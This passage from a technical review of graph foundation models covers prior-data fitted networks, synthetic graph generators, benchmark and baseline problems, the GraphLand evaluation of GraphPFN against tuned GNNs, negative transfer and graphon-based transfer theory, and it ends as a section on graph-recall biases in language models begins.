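PFNs keep much of the language-model recipe: a transformer, one large pretraining run, and in-context learning. But they do not train on a real-world corpus, so they do not learn the facts it contains. A PFN can learn only how to draw conclusions from labelled examples, and it needs some in every new dataset.

Abolhasani and Ganapathy (2026) compared real and artificial training data in *From Synthetic Databases to Relational Representations*. They pretrained a GNN on relational databases, froze it, and gave its output to a tabular PFN. The table shows the average AUC on classification tasks from databases not used in pretraining.

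| Pretraining data | Ten tasks | Six other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None, original features only | 51.2% | 58.5% |
| Real databases | 63.4% | 62.2% |
| Artificial databases | 64.6% | 65.2% |
| Real, then artificial | 67.2% | 65.5% |

Artificial data did at least as well as real data, though the difference on the ten tasks was about as large as the variation between training runs. Training on both was clearly better on the ten tasks but made almost no difference on the six. The artificial corpus contained 9,643 databases, while the real one came from only two groups of benchmark tasks, so the experiment compared plentiful artificial data with scarce real data. Also, 500 of the artificial databases copied the table layout of a real sales database from the software company SAP.

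None of the pretraining helped the frozen GNN predict numbers. Every version, including the one with only the original features, did worse on average than always guessing the mean, so the failure may be due more to this system than to artificial data.

### The designer sets the frequencies

In a collected corpus, how often a structure occurs depends on which graphs people happened to record. In a PFN's training data, it depends on the designer's settings. This could help to control bias, but it also makes the designer's choices part of the model's expectations. Wander's generator uses these proportions:

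| How the artificial graph is built | Share |
|---|---|
| Communities and popular nodes | 27% |
| Links between nodes close together in an artificial space | 18% |
| Links to neighbours on a ring, some moved at random | 15% |
| The same, with nodes arranged by label | 18% |
| Communities based on labels | 14% |
| Links based on similarity | 8% |

The last two kinds have an explicit homophily setting, which is high 70% of the time and low 30%, so graphs designed to have low homophily make up only 6.6% of the total. By contrast, on a homophily measure that is about 0 when links are unrelated to labels and 1 when they join only nodes with the same label, three quarters of the classification graphs from GraphPFN's generator score 0.08 or less. The real graph city-reviews scores 0.69.

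A designer can also accidentally set how often a pattern appears in the artificial graphs. The main text of the NodePFN paper defines homophily so that, at a setting of 0.1, two nodes with different labels are nine times as likely to be linked as two with the same label. The appendix uses another formula, under which nodes with the same label are always at least as likely to be linked as nodes with different labels. If the code follows the appendix, NodePFN never trained on a graph where nodes with different labels were more likely to be linked.

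Tichelman and colleagues proved how adding a new family of graphs to the generator changes the ideal prediction:

new prediction = (1 − β) × old prediction + β × the added family's prediction

where β is the probability, given the observed graph, that it came from the added family. Adding a family therefore does no harm where the observed graph rules it out, but can make predictions worse where the graph leaves room for doubt.

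In the chain of friends, the added family is the rule that friends rarely match, and β is 270/410, or 66%. If the designer had used that rule for 5% of the datasets instead of 30%, β would be 19%, and the probability that Eli matches Dev would rise from 34% to 67%, so the same evidence would favor a match instead of a mismatch. More labels can correct this. After three mismatched pairs in a row, the probability that the next pair matches would fall to 22%. But if the generator never used the rule, the ideal prediction would stay at 80% no matter how many mismatched pairs the new graph contained.

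## Do pretrained graph models beat models trained from scratch?

Most papers that introduce a pretrained graph model report that it beats GNNs trained from scratch. These reports have been unreliable because developers tested on a narrow range of graphs, compared their models with poorly tuned GNNs, and chose their own test conditions.

### Why published comparisons mislead

Three citation networks, Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, became the standard tests after an influential 2017 paper on GNNs used them. Bazhenov and colleagues point out that all three cover the same application, predicting a paper's subject. Later collections added little variety. Three of the five node datasets in the Open Graph Benchmark, released in 2020, are also citation networks. In all of these datasets, linked nodes usually share a label, so even very simple models can do well.

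Researchers long relied on a few datasets to study graphs whose edges mostly join unlike nodes, and Platonov and colleagues list serious faults in these datasets. The Texas dataset has fewer than 200 nodes, and one of its classes has only one node. Squirrel and Chameleon contain many duplicated nodes, so the training data can include copies of test nodes.

*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) measured how common such problems are by using language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. Among 2025 conference papers that used at least one of five common benchmark groups, 42% still used the group that includes Texas, Squirrel and Cornell. The edges in some of these datasets hardly matter. In 57% of the papers that report results on Cornell, the best known score of a plain neural network that ignores edges is higher than that of every graph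 method in the paper.

Weak baselines are even more common. In 67% of the papers, at least one result was significantly worse than a score that another paper had already reported for the same method. In 38.5% of the cases that Ritzert compared, the better score closed at least half of the gap between the weaker score and the best method of any kind. For example, if a paper reports 70% for a baseline, another paper reached 76% with the same method, and the best method scores 80%, the better score closes 60% of the gap.

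Poor tuning may not explain all of these differences. Ritzert's software cannot always detect whether two papers used the same test conditions, and a paper with dozens of results is more likely to include at least one weak result. But the rate was lower on the Open Graph Benchmark, where researchers can look up the best scores on a public leaderboard.

Most older datasets have no fixed division into training and test nodes, and Platonov and colleagues note that some papers copy baseline scores from earlier work while testing their own model on a different division. *Evaluation Rigor from Graph Neural Networks to Graph Foundation Models* (Kurashkin, Tynchenko and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 studies and found that only 2 of 25 central ones used a formal significance test to compare methods. Reported gains repeatedly shrank or vanished when researchers tuned a simple baseline equally well,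 fixed a faulty data split, or tested a pretrained model on data it had not seen.

Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Learning Will Lose Relevance Due To Poor Benchmarks*, called for realistic datasets and standard evaluations, and two new benchmarks are meant to provide them. *GraphBench* (2025) covers tasks on nodes, edges and whole graphs, as well as graph generation, in areas from social science to chip design. GraphLand focuses on node property prediction, the task most of the models discussed so far were built for.

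### GraphLand

The 14 datasets in GraphLand include the H&M products and city roads from earlier sections. Other tasks are to detect fraudulent websites and reviews, and to predict how often people click on ads and how many views a Twitch streamer gets. The graphs have between 11,800 and 2.9 million nodes, with both numerical and categorical features. Their shapes differ widely. On average, two H&M products are 2.5 steps apart, while two road segments in the larger of the two cities are 194 steps apart.

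Bazhenov and colleagues checked that the edges are useful by training neural networks that differed only in message passing. On hm-categories, the network without message passing predicted the right product category 38% of the time, and the best network with it did so 69% of the time. On twitch-views, the streaming data, the network without message passing explained 13% of the variation in views, and the best network with it explained 76%.

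GraphLand also specifies which nodes models train on. In one split, they train on a random 10% of the nodes, and in another on a random 50%. Most datasets also have a third split, in which models train on the oldest 50%, as a company would have to do when predicting for new customers or products. The third split is much harder. On hm-categories, a graph transformer scored 79% when trained on a random half of the nodes and 63% when trained on the oldest half. It scored 60% when the newer products were also missing from the graph during training.

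### The June 2026 evaluation

In June 2026, Platonov and colleagues compared nine pretrained models with GNNs on ten GraphLand datasets. They left out the other four, which have more than a million nodes, because none of the nine models could process them. They gave every model 10% of the nodes to learn from and another 10% for choosing settings, then tested it on the remaining 80%. Each score is an average over ten runs.

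The team used eight GNNs, made up of two improved versions of each of four designs. Two of the designs, GCN and GraphSAGE, combine neighbours by a fixed rule, while GAT and a local graph transformer learn how much weight to give each neighbour. The improvements, such as normalisation, which keeps a network's internal values in a stable range, are standard in other fields. For every GNN and dataset, the team ran 100 trials of an automatic search over settings such as the learning rate and the number of layers. Pretrained models have a fixed design, so for fine-tuning the team searched over only ten learning rates.

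Six of the nine pretrained models were OpenGraph, AnyGraph, TS-GNN, GCOPE, SAMGPT and MDGFM. The other three, G2T-FM, TAG and GraphPFN, are prior-data fitted networks (PFNs). GCOPE, SAMGPT and MDGFM compress features to a common length.

The table gives results for three datasets. The city-reviews task is to find users who post fraudulent reviews. It is scored by average precision, which is high when a model ranks the fraudulent users above the others. For the road speeds, the score is the share of the variation in speed that the model explains, so always guessing the average speed scores 0. All scores have a maximum of 100.

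| Model | hm-categories | city-reviews | city-roads-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight GNNs | 73.5 | 78.5 | 60.2 |
| Weakest of eight GNNs | 62.5 | 76.6 | 59.3 |
| Best of the six models outside the PFN family | 20.1 | 66.1 | cannot predict numbers |
| G2T-FM, no fine-tuning | 58.1 | 79.0 | 65.2 |
| G2T-FM, fine-tuned | 65.6 | 80.7 | 66.3 |
| GraphPFN, no fine-tuning | 55.3 | 80.3 | 64.9 |
| GraphPFN, fine-tuned | 78.7 | 80.9 | 67.3 |

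The six pretrained models outside the PFN family could run only on the four classification datasets, where each scored below all eight GNNs. The closest result was GCOPE's on city-reviews, ten points behind the weakest GNN. None of the six scored higher on any dataset than the plain network that Bazhenov and colleagues had trained on the features alone, without edges.

Fine-tuned GraphPFN came first on all ten datasets. It beat the best GNN by an average of 4.7 points, with leads ranging from 1.0 point on twitch-views to 8.8 points on the larger city's roads.

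The hm-categories column also shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Fine-tuned G2T-FM beat two of the eight GNNs and lost to the other six, so a developer who had compared it with only one GNN could have reported either a win or a loss.

Without fine-tuning, GraphPFN beat every GNN on seven of the ten datasets. It trailed the best GNN by 18 points on hm-categories, by 5 on twitch-views and by 1 on avazu-ctr, the advertising dataset. The number of classes may explain the gap on hm-categories. According to Eremeev and colleagues, tabular foundation models often support at most ten classes directly, and hm-categories has 21, so the model has to split the task into smaller problems and combine the answers. G2T-FM and TAG also trailed the best GNN by about 15 points there without fine-tuning, which fits this explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

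### The cost of a prediction

GraphPFN needs a lot of computing time to reach its accuracy. The table shows how long the models took to predict labels for a whole dataset on one A100 GPU and how long the full search for good settings took.

| | tolokers-2 | city-roads-M | city-reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 11,800 | 57,100 | 148,800 |
| Prediction, GNNs | 0.04–0.07 s | 0.02–0.04 s | 0.13–1.19 s |
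| Prediction, GraphPFN | 6 s | 16 s | 91 s |
| Prediction, G2T-FM | 9 s | 38 s | 6.6 min |
| Search for settings, GNNs | 2.2 h–1.8 days | 1.7–5.7 h | 7 h–2.5 days |
| Search for settings, GraphPFN | 40 min | 3.2 h | 1.1 days |

TAG took more than half an hour on city-reviews. A GNN stores what it has learned in its weights, whereas a PFN has to process the labelled examples again whenever it makes predictions. GraphPFN's grid of vectors also takes up a lot of memory, and fine-tuning on city-reviews took 147 GB, more than a single 80 GB GPU has.

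GraphPFN and G2T-FM are slow partly because, by default, they average ten passes with different random choices. When Platonov and colleagues used a single pass on eight of the datasets, fine-tuned GraphPFN still beat the best GNN on all eight. One pass takes about a tenth of the time, but on city-roads-M that is still around 80 times as long as a GNN takes.

Platonov and colleagues consider prediction time the most important measure of efficiency in industry, where many services must respond almost immediately. A bank that has to approve payments within a fraction of a second might prefer a GNN that is slightly less accurate but faster. When development time matters more, a PFN has the advantage because it can make predictions for a new dataset without further training.

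### How far to trust the result

GraphLand, GraphPFN, G2T-FM and the evaluation all come from the same group at Yandex Research and HSE University. All four researchers who ran the evaluation helped to develop GraphPFN, and three of them built GraphLand. They know which kinds of data the benchmark contains and could have designed the model to suit that data, even unintentionally. Eremeev and colleagues tracked GraphPFN's scores on several GraphLand datasets during pretraining. They state that they used these scores only to analyse the training afterwards, not to choose a version of the model, but this does not rule out a more general influence on the design.

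To its credit, the group compared its own model, GraphPFN, with stronger GNNs in the June evaluation than in the paper that introduced it. On twitch-views, the best GNN in the earlier paper scored 75.5, 3.5 points behind fine-tuned GraphPFN. In June, a better GNN scored 78.0 and cut the lead to 1.0. On artnet-exp, a classification task on a social network of artists, G2T-FM without fine-tuning scored 48.4, which beat the best GNN in the earlier paper (46.4) but not the best one in June (49.4). GraphPFN's scores on the eight datasets common to both papers are identical, so the June evaluation provides new measurements of the GNNs but not of GraphPFN.

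Eremeev and colleagues also tested GraphPFN on five older datasets, including PubMed. The fine-tuned model beat the GNNs on all five, but fine-tuned G2T-FM beat it on two. Without fine-tuning, GraphPFN scored slightly below a GNN on two datasets.

Even if the scores are right, much of the gain may come from pretraining on tables. The tabular model inside G2T-FM was never trained on graphs, yet after fine-tuning, G2T-FM beat all eight GNNs on eight of the ten GraphLand datasets. Older methods for tables can do well too. Bazhenov and colleagues gave LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, summaries of each node's neighbours as extra columns. It scored 61 on city-roads-M, slightly above the best GNN in the June evaluation, which included no tree-based models. On hm-categories, the same method scored only 57, far below the best GNN.

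GraphPFN's lead over G2T-FM therefore better indicates how much its graph layers and graph pretraining contribute. After fine-tuning, the lead was 13 points on hm-categories but only 1 point on city-roads-M and 0.3 points on city-reviews.

The June evaluation tested only node property prediction, on a single split with a random 10% of nodes for training. GNNs improve considerably with more labels. In the tests by Bazhenov and colleagues, the graph transformer's score on hm-categories rose from 69% to 79% when the training share grew from 10% to 50%. GraphPFN might keep its lead with more labels or on the harder split by time, but the evaluation didn't test either. It also didn't test link prediction or whole-graph tasks. GraphBFF won on link tasks, but on Meta's private data and against deliberately small models.

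### Results from other groups

*LoGIC* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) partially checks the Yandex group's results. The team, from South China University of Technology and Meta, ran GraphPFN without fine-tuning on its own hardware. The model scored 51.86 on artnet-exp and 64.86 on city-roads-M, close to the published 51.79 and 64.85. However, the team used the Yandex group's published scores for the GNNs and did not check the fine-tuned model, so GraphPFN's ten first places still rest on one group's measurements.

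Yang and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce memory use and running time. LoGIC divides the nodes to be predicted into local clusters and gives the model only a selection of labelled nodes for each cluster, plus some unlabelled neighbours. On artnet-exp, this cut GraphPFN's memory use from 19.6 to 8.2 GB and its running time from 40 to 30 seconds, with no loss of accuracy. LoGIC also made it possible to run a frozen model on pokec-regions, a GraphLand social network with 1.6 million people, where the task is to predict which of 183 regions each person comes from. The model was right 36% of the time and took 40 minutes for 76,800 people. The GNNs that Bazhenov and colleagues trained on this network scored between 35% and 46%, though on a different set of test nodes.

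NodePFN, from a third group, offers some support for PFNs in general. Choi and colleagues tested it on artificial versions of Cora with different levels of homophily, the share of edges that join papers on the same subject. GCN and GAT did badly when homophily was low, while NodePFN remained accurate at every level. However, a plain network that ignored the edges was also stable, so the test mainly shows that message passing works poorly between unlike nodes, which was already known.

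*Evaluating Progress in Graph Foundation Models*, a benchmark by researchers in Hong Kong, Singapore and mainland China, is independent of the Yandex group but tests different models under different conditions. Its 33 datasets cover seven topics, including citations, finance and molecules, and six formats, such as graphs that change over time and graphs with several types of node. A comparison that varies only the topic cannot show whether a model can handle a change of format, such as from a citation network containing only papers to one that also has nodes for authors and venues.

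One study pretrained eight models on a mixture of graphs, then gave them one or five labelled examples per class from a new dataset. For comparison, it trained two graph neural networks (GNNs), GCN and GAT, from scratch on the same examples. The best pretrained model beat both GNNs on most datasets, but no single model was consistently best. With one example per class on T-Finance, a financial network, a pretrained model called G2P2 scored 63%, GAT 54% and GCN 42%. On ogbn-mag, a large academic graph, the best pretrained model scored 5.9% and GCN 5.8%, while four other pretrained models scored below 3%.

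Scores based on so few examples vary greatly with the choice of examples. GAT's results on T-Finance had a standard deviation of 38 points. Even averaged over 50 sets of examples, GAT's score is uncertain by about 38/√50 ≈ 5 points, so G2P2's nine-point lead over GAT is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

The team also tested the models on graphs from their pretraining data. GraphPrompt, a method pretrained only on the target graph, beat all eight models on Cora and on Elliptic, a graph of Bitcoin transactions. On ACM, an academic graph with several types of node, a method designed for such graphs scored 81%, far ahead of all eight. Both results suggest that pretraining on many kinds of graph can be less useful than pretraining on the kind being tested.

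GCOPE, SAMGPT and MDGFM were tested in both this benchmark and the June evaluation. SAMGPT was among the more competitive models here but scored below every GNN on GraphLand. The number of labels is probably a major reason for the difference. One example per class would mean 21 labelled products on hm-categories, whereas the GNNs in the June evaluation were trained on about 4,650. With only 21 labels, a GNN has little to learn from, and a developer has almost no data for tuning it. The datasets also differ, since this benchmark includes Chameleon, which has duplicated nodes, and Actor, whose edges appear to be of little use. The benchmark's results therefore suggest that these pretrained models can help when labels are extremely scarce, but the results do not contradict the finding that tuned GNNs beat them when a few thousand labels are available. The benchmark includes no PFNs because their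 pretraining uses labels.

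## When does training on one kind of graph help or harm on another?

CiteSeer is a citation network whose papers fall into six subjects. *All in One and One for All* trained a standard GNN from scratch to predict a paper's subject, using one labelled paper per subject, and its accuracy was 43.6%. The study also pretrained the same kind of network on nine other graphs with a contrastive objective, then fine-tuned it on equally few CiteSeer labels, and accuracy fell to 31.4%. This is an example of *negative transfer*, in which pretraining on one kind of data worsens results on another.

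The same procedure helped on other graphs. Each row of the table shows one target graph, with the other nine used for training. The last column shows the team's own method, GCOPE, which links the training graphs through extra coordinator nodes.

| Target graph | From scratch | Pretrained on nine others | Pretrained with GCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 43.6% | 31.4% | 37.0% |
| Cora | 30.1% | 25.1% | 33.7% |
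| Wisconsin | 62.9% | 52.5% | 66.1% |
| Photo (Amazon products) | 46.0% | 55.3% | 56.4% |
| Texas | 58.1% | 73.5% | 77.4% |

Across all ten targets, plain pretraining lowered four scores and raised six, two of them by less than half a point. Scores based on one example per class are noisy, but the drop on CiteSeer is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. GCOPE undid the harm on Cora and Wisconsin, but on CiteSeer this GNN still did better without any pretraining.

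*All in One and One for All* attributes the harm to features that mean different things in different graphs and to differences in homophily, since edges mostly join unlike nodes in five of the ten graphs. Homophily cannot fully explain the results. Edges mostly join like nodes in both CiteSeer and Photo, and their training mixtures shared eight of nine graphs, yet CiteSeer lost 12 points and Photo gained 9. CiteSeer lost points even though its mixture included two other citation networks.

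### Similar topics are a poor guide

*Towards Graph Foundation Models* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes transfer within a domain, between domains and between tasks. The evidence is mixed on whether transfer between domains gets worse, as one would expect, when their subjects are less similar.

*ZeroG* (2024) introduces a model for text-attributed graphs and compares pretraining on the target's own domain with pretraining on another. Pretraining on another domain lowered accuracy by 11.8% on CiteSeer and 8.9% on PubMed but only 1.1% on Cora, although all three are citation networks. Pretraining on Amazon product graphs worked better than pretraining on academic citation graphs for Wiki-CS, a graph of Wikipedia articles on computer science.

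Results for molecules are also puzzling. *Topology Only Pre-Training* (2023), which ignores node features during pretraining, found that non-molecular graphs were better training data than molecules, even for test sets that included molecules. Leaving out any one of the five non-molecular sources did not remove the advantage, though leaving out a set of Twitch networks lowered the score on one molecular dataset almost to chance. In *Evaluating Progress in Graph Foundation Models*, the model MDGPT classified molecules in the PCBA dataset with 62.5% accuracy after training on citation networks alone, and 55.5% after training on a mixture that contained molecules. Those scores have standard deviations above 20 points, so they show only that adding molecules brought no clear benefit.

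Transfer can also work well between very different kinds of graph. After Tang and Chen pretrained their random-walk model on a citation network, it beat individually trained models by more than ten points at predicting links in WN18RR, a knowledge graph of word meanings. Both graphs come with text, which gives the model a shared kind of input.

Whether pretraining on one graph helps or harms performance on another can depend on the training objective. Song and colleagues pretrained on one large citation graph and tested link prediction on CiteSeer, where a network without pretraining scored 59.4 out of 100. Pretraining by reconstructing masked features raised the score to 66.9, while VGAE, an objective that reconstructs edges, lowered it to 50.0. Yet VGAE raised accuracy on a product-rating task from 25.7% to 35.3%, even though, of the eight test graphs, the product graph's features were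 the furthest from those of the training graph and CiteSeer's were the closest. When the team fine-tuned all the weights to classify nodes, the choice of objective made almost no difference, with average accuracy between 71.8% and 72.2% with any pretraining or none.

Adding more domains does not reliably help either. In *More Domains, No Gains?*, Tong, Shan and colleagues (2026) increased the number of training graphs from one to five while keeping the amount of training fixed. The performance of four existing multi-domain methods changed by at most 0.63 points on any of six targets. The team suspects that the graphs interfere with each other, each pulling the shared weights in a different direction. In two of the methods, the training loss sometimes more than tripled from one training pass to the next.

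Their remedy, FLO, trains a second network that sees features but no edges, and has each network learn from a slowly changing average of the other. FLO gained between 1.4 and 6.3 points from the extra domains. All six graphs were academic or Amazon graphs, so the experiment shows little about more distant domains. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Graph Foundation Models* that a shared model may also become biased towards whichever domain dominates its training data.

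### Each domain as a generator

According to *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, nobody can yet predict which domains are compatible. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide a partial theory in *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?* They treat each domain as a random generator from which its graphs are sampled, and ask how much a fixed model's output can change when its input comes from a different domain.

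The generator is a *graphon*, a function W(u, v) that gives the connection strength of any two positions between 0 and 1. To make a graph with *n* nodes, we draw *n* random positions and look up the strength for each pair. Take, for example,

W(u, v) = 0.5 + 0.4 cos(2π(u − v))

The positions behave like points on a ring, where 0 and 1 are the same point. Nodes at 0.1 and 0.2 are close together and have a connection strength of 0.82, while nodes at 0.1 and 0.6 are on opposite sides and have a strength of 0.1. Samples of 100 and 10,000 nodes differ in detail but share the ring pattern, so the function lets us compare graphs of different sizes.

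A second domain might have a weaker ring, 0.5 + 0.2 cos(2π(u − v)). Zhu and colleagues treat each generator as a rule for averaging values over neighbours and apply both rules to the same values. They define the mismatch as the largest possible difference between the two results when the input values have a fixed overall size. For the two rings this is 0.1. Because the numbering of positions is arbitrary, they allow one generator's positions to be rearranged to match the other's.

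For graphs G₁ and G₂ from two generators, Zhu and colleagues proved that

change in output ≤ K × (ε₁ + ε_gen + ε₂)

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are sampling errors, which measure how far each graph differs from its own generator, and ε_gen is the mismatch between the generators. K depends on the model and on how it describes nodes.

The three terms correspond to the steps of a route from G₁ to its generator, then to the second generator, then to G₂. The total change cannot exceed the sum of the changes at each step. Sampling errors arise because randomly placed nodes leave gaps in some parts of the ring and clump together in others. More nodes cover the ring more evenly. For smooth generators, the error shrinks roughly as 1/√*n*, so quadrupling the number of nodes roughly halves it.

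The mismatch doesn't depend on *n*. Suppose each sampling error is 0.1 with 100 nodes and 0.01 with 10,000. For the two rings, whose mismatch is 0.1, the sum falls from 0.3 to 0.12, but adding more nodes can't bring it below 0.1.

Part of K is the model's sensitivity, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Zhu and colleagues estimated this sensitivity at about 4.4 for AnyGraph and 20 for GFT by slightly changing the models' inputs in 30 random directions. The true values may be higher, since random directions can miss the most sensitive one.

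The bound limits how much the output changes, but it doesn't limit the loss of accuracy. A model that gives the same answer for every graph satisfies the bound perfectly but is useless, because a good classifier should change its output when the right answer changes. The theory also takes the model as given, so it doesn't make the comparison that defines negative transfer, between pretraining and no pretraining. It gives a reason to expect similar behaviour on similar domains, but it doesn't imply that the model will perform worse on a dissimilar one.

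### Positional encodings and the gaps between eigenvalues

The theory covers graphs without node features, so the model's input for each node is a *positional encoding*, a list of numbers that represents the node's position in the graph. These numbers usually come from eigenvectors of the graph's adjacency matrix. An eigenvector assigns a value to each node. Replacing each node's value with the sum of its neighbours' values, weighted by connection strength and divided by *n*, multiplies every value by the same factor, called the eigenvalue.

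On the first ring, one eigenvector is high at the top and low at the bottom, and another is high on the right and low on the left. Because both have the eigenvalue 0.2, any rotation of the pair is equally valid, and a tiny change in the graph can determine which pair the computer returns. That tiny change may therefore alter the coordinates of nearly every node.

Near-ties cause similar trouble. Zhu and colleagues proved that the encoding's contribution to K is at most proportional to

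√*k* / γ

where *k* is the number of eigenvectors used and γ is the smallest gap between one of their eigenvalues and any other eigenvalue. With 8 eigenvectors and a smallest gap of 0.05, this is 57. With 32 eigenvectors and a gap of 0.01, it is 566. A longer encoding gives the model more information about each node, but it can also turn a small difference between graphs into a large difference in the input.

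An alternative is to encode the space that a group of eigenvectors spans instead of encoding each eigenvector separately. Rotating the two ring patterns leaves their shared space unchanged, so only the gap between the group's eigenvalues and the remaining ones matters. But in the experiments, encodings of this type also did worse as *k* grew. Zhu and colleagues point out that their version included learned parts, which the theory doesn't cover, and that their generators didn't produce the pattern of eigenvalue gaps that should favor the method, so the predicted advantage remains untested.

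### What happened in the experiments

In the main experiment, a model had to identify which of eight artificial generators had produced a graph. The training graphs had 128 to 1,024 nodes, and the 200 test graphs also included some with 2,048. Zhu and colleagues kept the total number of training nodes fixed and gradually moved them from small graphs to large ones.

As larger graphs replaced smaller ones in the training set, test error followed a U-shape, falling and then rising, even though the encodings of the training and test graphs became steadily more alike. Error on the 2,048-node graphs soon approached zero. The later rise came from the smaller test graphs, because the model had seen too few of that size. The total number of training graphs also fell, from about 520 per generator with only small graphs to about 130 with only large ones, which may have contributed. A message-passing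 GNN produced the same U-shape, so the effect does not depend on one architecture.

The team then took a mixture with a test error below 5% and replaced half of the test graphs with samples from altered generators. The error on the unchanged half stayed about the same. On the other half, even the smallest change to the generators raised the error sharply, and from then on that half accounted for most of the total error. This fits the theory, in which mismatch can dominate even when sampling error is small.

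A third experiment varied the number of eigenvectors in the encoding. Using too few left out information the model needed, while using too many made it less accurate, especially on the largest graphs, as the formula for K suggests.

The theory also suggests reducing sampling error by estimating each class's generator from the training graphs and sampling larger graphs from it. In the artificial task, adding 1% of such graphs, about twice the usual size, helped when the training sizes were badly balanced. The table shows the test errors on three collections of real social graphs.

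| Synthetic graphs added | COLLAB | IMDB-BINARY | REDDIT-BINARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 46.3% | 41.1% |
| 1% | 40.7% | 46.3% | 43.7% |
| 2% | 44.3% | 46.3% | 42.9% |
| 3% | 42.6% | 45.1% | 40.8% |
| 4% | 43.6% | 53.7% | 41.8% |
| 5% | 47.5% | 46.3% | 43.3% |

The results give little support to Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that modest additions can help and large ones can hurt. The error on COLLAB falls by three points at 1% but is above its starting level at 2%, which looks more like random variation than a trend, and they do not report how much the results varied between runs. On IMDB-BINARY, which has two classes, the error is 46.3% in four of the six rows and 53.7% in another. These add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the model gave every graph the same label and switched to the other label in one run. GraphProp classified 85% of the same collection correctly, so the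 model in this experiment had learned little that extra graphs could improve.

### Sparse graphs, features and labels

Graphons describe dense graphs, in which the average number of links per node grows in proportion to the number of nodes. The artificial generators have an average connection strength of 0.5. Most real networks are far sparser. According to the counts in *Evaluating Progress in Graph Foundation Models*, fewer than one in 300 pairs of papers in Cora are linked. In DGraph, a financial network with 3.7 million nodes, about one pair of nodes in 1.6 million is linked.

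The restriction to dense graphs matters because the theory, applied directly, could not distinguish a large road map from a large friendship network. If nobody in a network of *n* people has more than 100 links, no eigenvalue can exceed 100/*n*, which is 0.0001 for a million people. As such networks grow, their generators all approach zero, and so does the mismatch between any two of them. The gaps between eigenvalues also shrink towards zero, so the limit on K grows without bound. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this restriction. They expect the division into sampling error, mismatch and encoding stability to apply in a theory of sparse graphs too, with different rates and constants.

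The theory also leaves out node features and, for tasks on nodes, the relation between edges and labels. Among the five friends, 80% of friendships join people with the same gym membership. If Ana and Dev were left-handed and the others right-handed, only 20% of friendships would join people with the same handedness. Both tasks use the same graph, so the mismatch is zero, but a model that had learned to copy labels from neighbours would predict gym membership well and handedness badly.

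A model may also need to convert edges into a common form when it moves between domains. When *ReCoG* used raw edges instead of contexts built by shared comparison rules, its accuracy with one example per class fell by an average of 10.3 points on six unseen graphs, and by 21.5 points on Cora. Adapting a graphon theory to such data would require a measure of mismatch that covers connections, features and labels together.

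### Can one architecture suit every range?

Even on the same graph, two tasks may need information from different distances. *Can Graph Foundation Models Generalize Over Architecture?* calls this distance the *range*. For a model, the range is the average distance between a node and the nodes that affect its prediction, weighted by how strongly they affect it. GraphAny's five predictions use information from at most two steps away, so its range cannot exceed two, whatever weights it learns. A GNN with two layers has the same limit.

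To test the consequences, the team gave each node in an artificial graph a random number and labelled it by the sign of the sum of the numbers exactly *k* steps away. In the graph of five friends, Eli's label would depend on Cleo for *k* = 2 and on Ana and Ben for *k* = 3. A two-layer model receives no information about Ana or Ben when it predicts Eli's label, so for *k* = 3 it can do no better than chance. GraphAny did little better than chance for every *k* above 1. Its two-step average includes nodes two steps away, but mixes in information from closer nodes.

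Four extensions of GraphAny added predictions with a longer reach to improve its accuracy on long-range tasks. Some helped at particular distances, but none exceeded about 80% accuracy at any distance, and all four lowered average accuracy on 25 standard benchmarks by 3 to 5 points. The extra predictions were mostly noise on tasks that did not need them. A design that suits long-range tasks can therefore harm accuracy on short-range ones, even when the training data stay the same.

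The team's alternative, GOBLIN, chooses its reach separately for each new graph. It tries 25 ways of averaging over the graph, some at a specific distance and some spreading gradually outwards, and scores each on labelled nodes set aside for testing. It keeps four, and a small pretrained network sets the weight of each at every node. GOBLIN exceeded 90% accuracy on the artificial task at every distance from one to eight.

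GOBLIN's advantage was smaller on real data, where it averaged 68.0% on the 25 benchmarks, compared with 66.2% for TS-GNN and 65.8% for GraphAny. Most of this lead comes from a few datasets, including Squirrel, which has duplicated nodes, and an airport network where GOBLIN's score varied by about 10 points between runs. On Wiki-CS, GOBLIN scored 63%, 11 points below GraphAny.

The team also tested four city road networks, where predicting how accessible a junction is can require information from up to 16 steps away. GOBLIN averaged 23.5%, GraphAny 18.5% and TS-GNN 17.4%. GNNs trained separately on each city scored 21.1%, but the team had limited them to two layers and reports that deeper networks do much better on these roads. Choosing the range for each graph also takes time, because GOBLIN must construct and test many averaging rules before making a prediction. The team presents GOBLIN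 as a demonstration, since the simple linear predictions it combines are too weak for many complex tasks.

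## What biases do language models show when they recall a graph?

A pretrained model can do well on a new kind of graph and still make systematic errors. Graph recall is a simple test for such errors, in which a person or model reads a description of who is linked to whom and later lists the links. The description contains every link, so any extra triangles in the list came from the person or model. Wang, Cui and Kleinberg (2024), in *Microstructures and Accuracy of Graph Recall by Large Language Models*, gave this test to language models and concluded that the models favour triangles and certain two-step paths. They also warned that graph foundation models could develop a similar bias.

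### How people remember networks

*Network Representation Capacity* (Sun, Brashears and Smith, 2021) notes that sociologists often map social networks by asking people about their contacts, and that the accuracy of these reports is heavily debated. In 2013 Matthew Brashears published an experiment on what makes a network easier to remember. According to Live Science's *How the Brain Remembers Your Sister's Cousin's Boyfriend*, participants correctly recalled about half of the relationships in kinship networks without triangles and about 73% in those with triangles. The networks with triangles contained twice as many relationships, so participants remembered almost three times as many in total.

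The explanation is a kind of compression. Someone who remembers that Ana, Ben and Cleo are a group of friends has stored three friendships as one fact. The same shortcut can lead someone who knows that Cleo is friends with both Ben and Dev to wrongly remember that Ben and Dev are friends.

Brashears and Quintane (2015) analysed which small patterns people add or lose when they recall a network. Their 301 participants read a short story about 15 people, with sentences such as "James sings in a choir with Anne", and later named who had been in contact with whom. Some read about a network with several cliques (groups whose members are all linked to each other), and others about a network with none. Both groups recalled too many triangles, especially the group whose network had no cliques.

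### The test for language models

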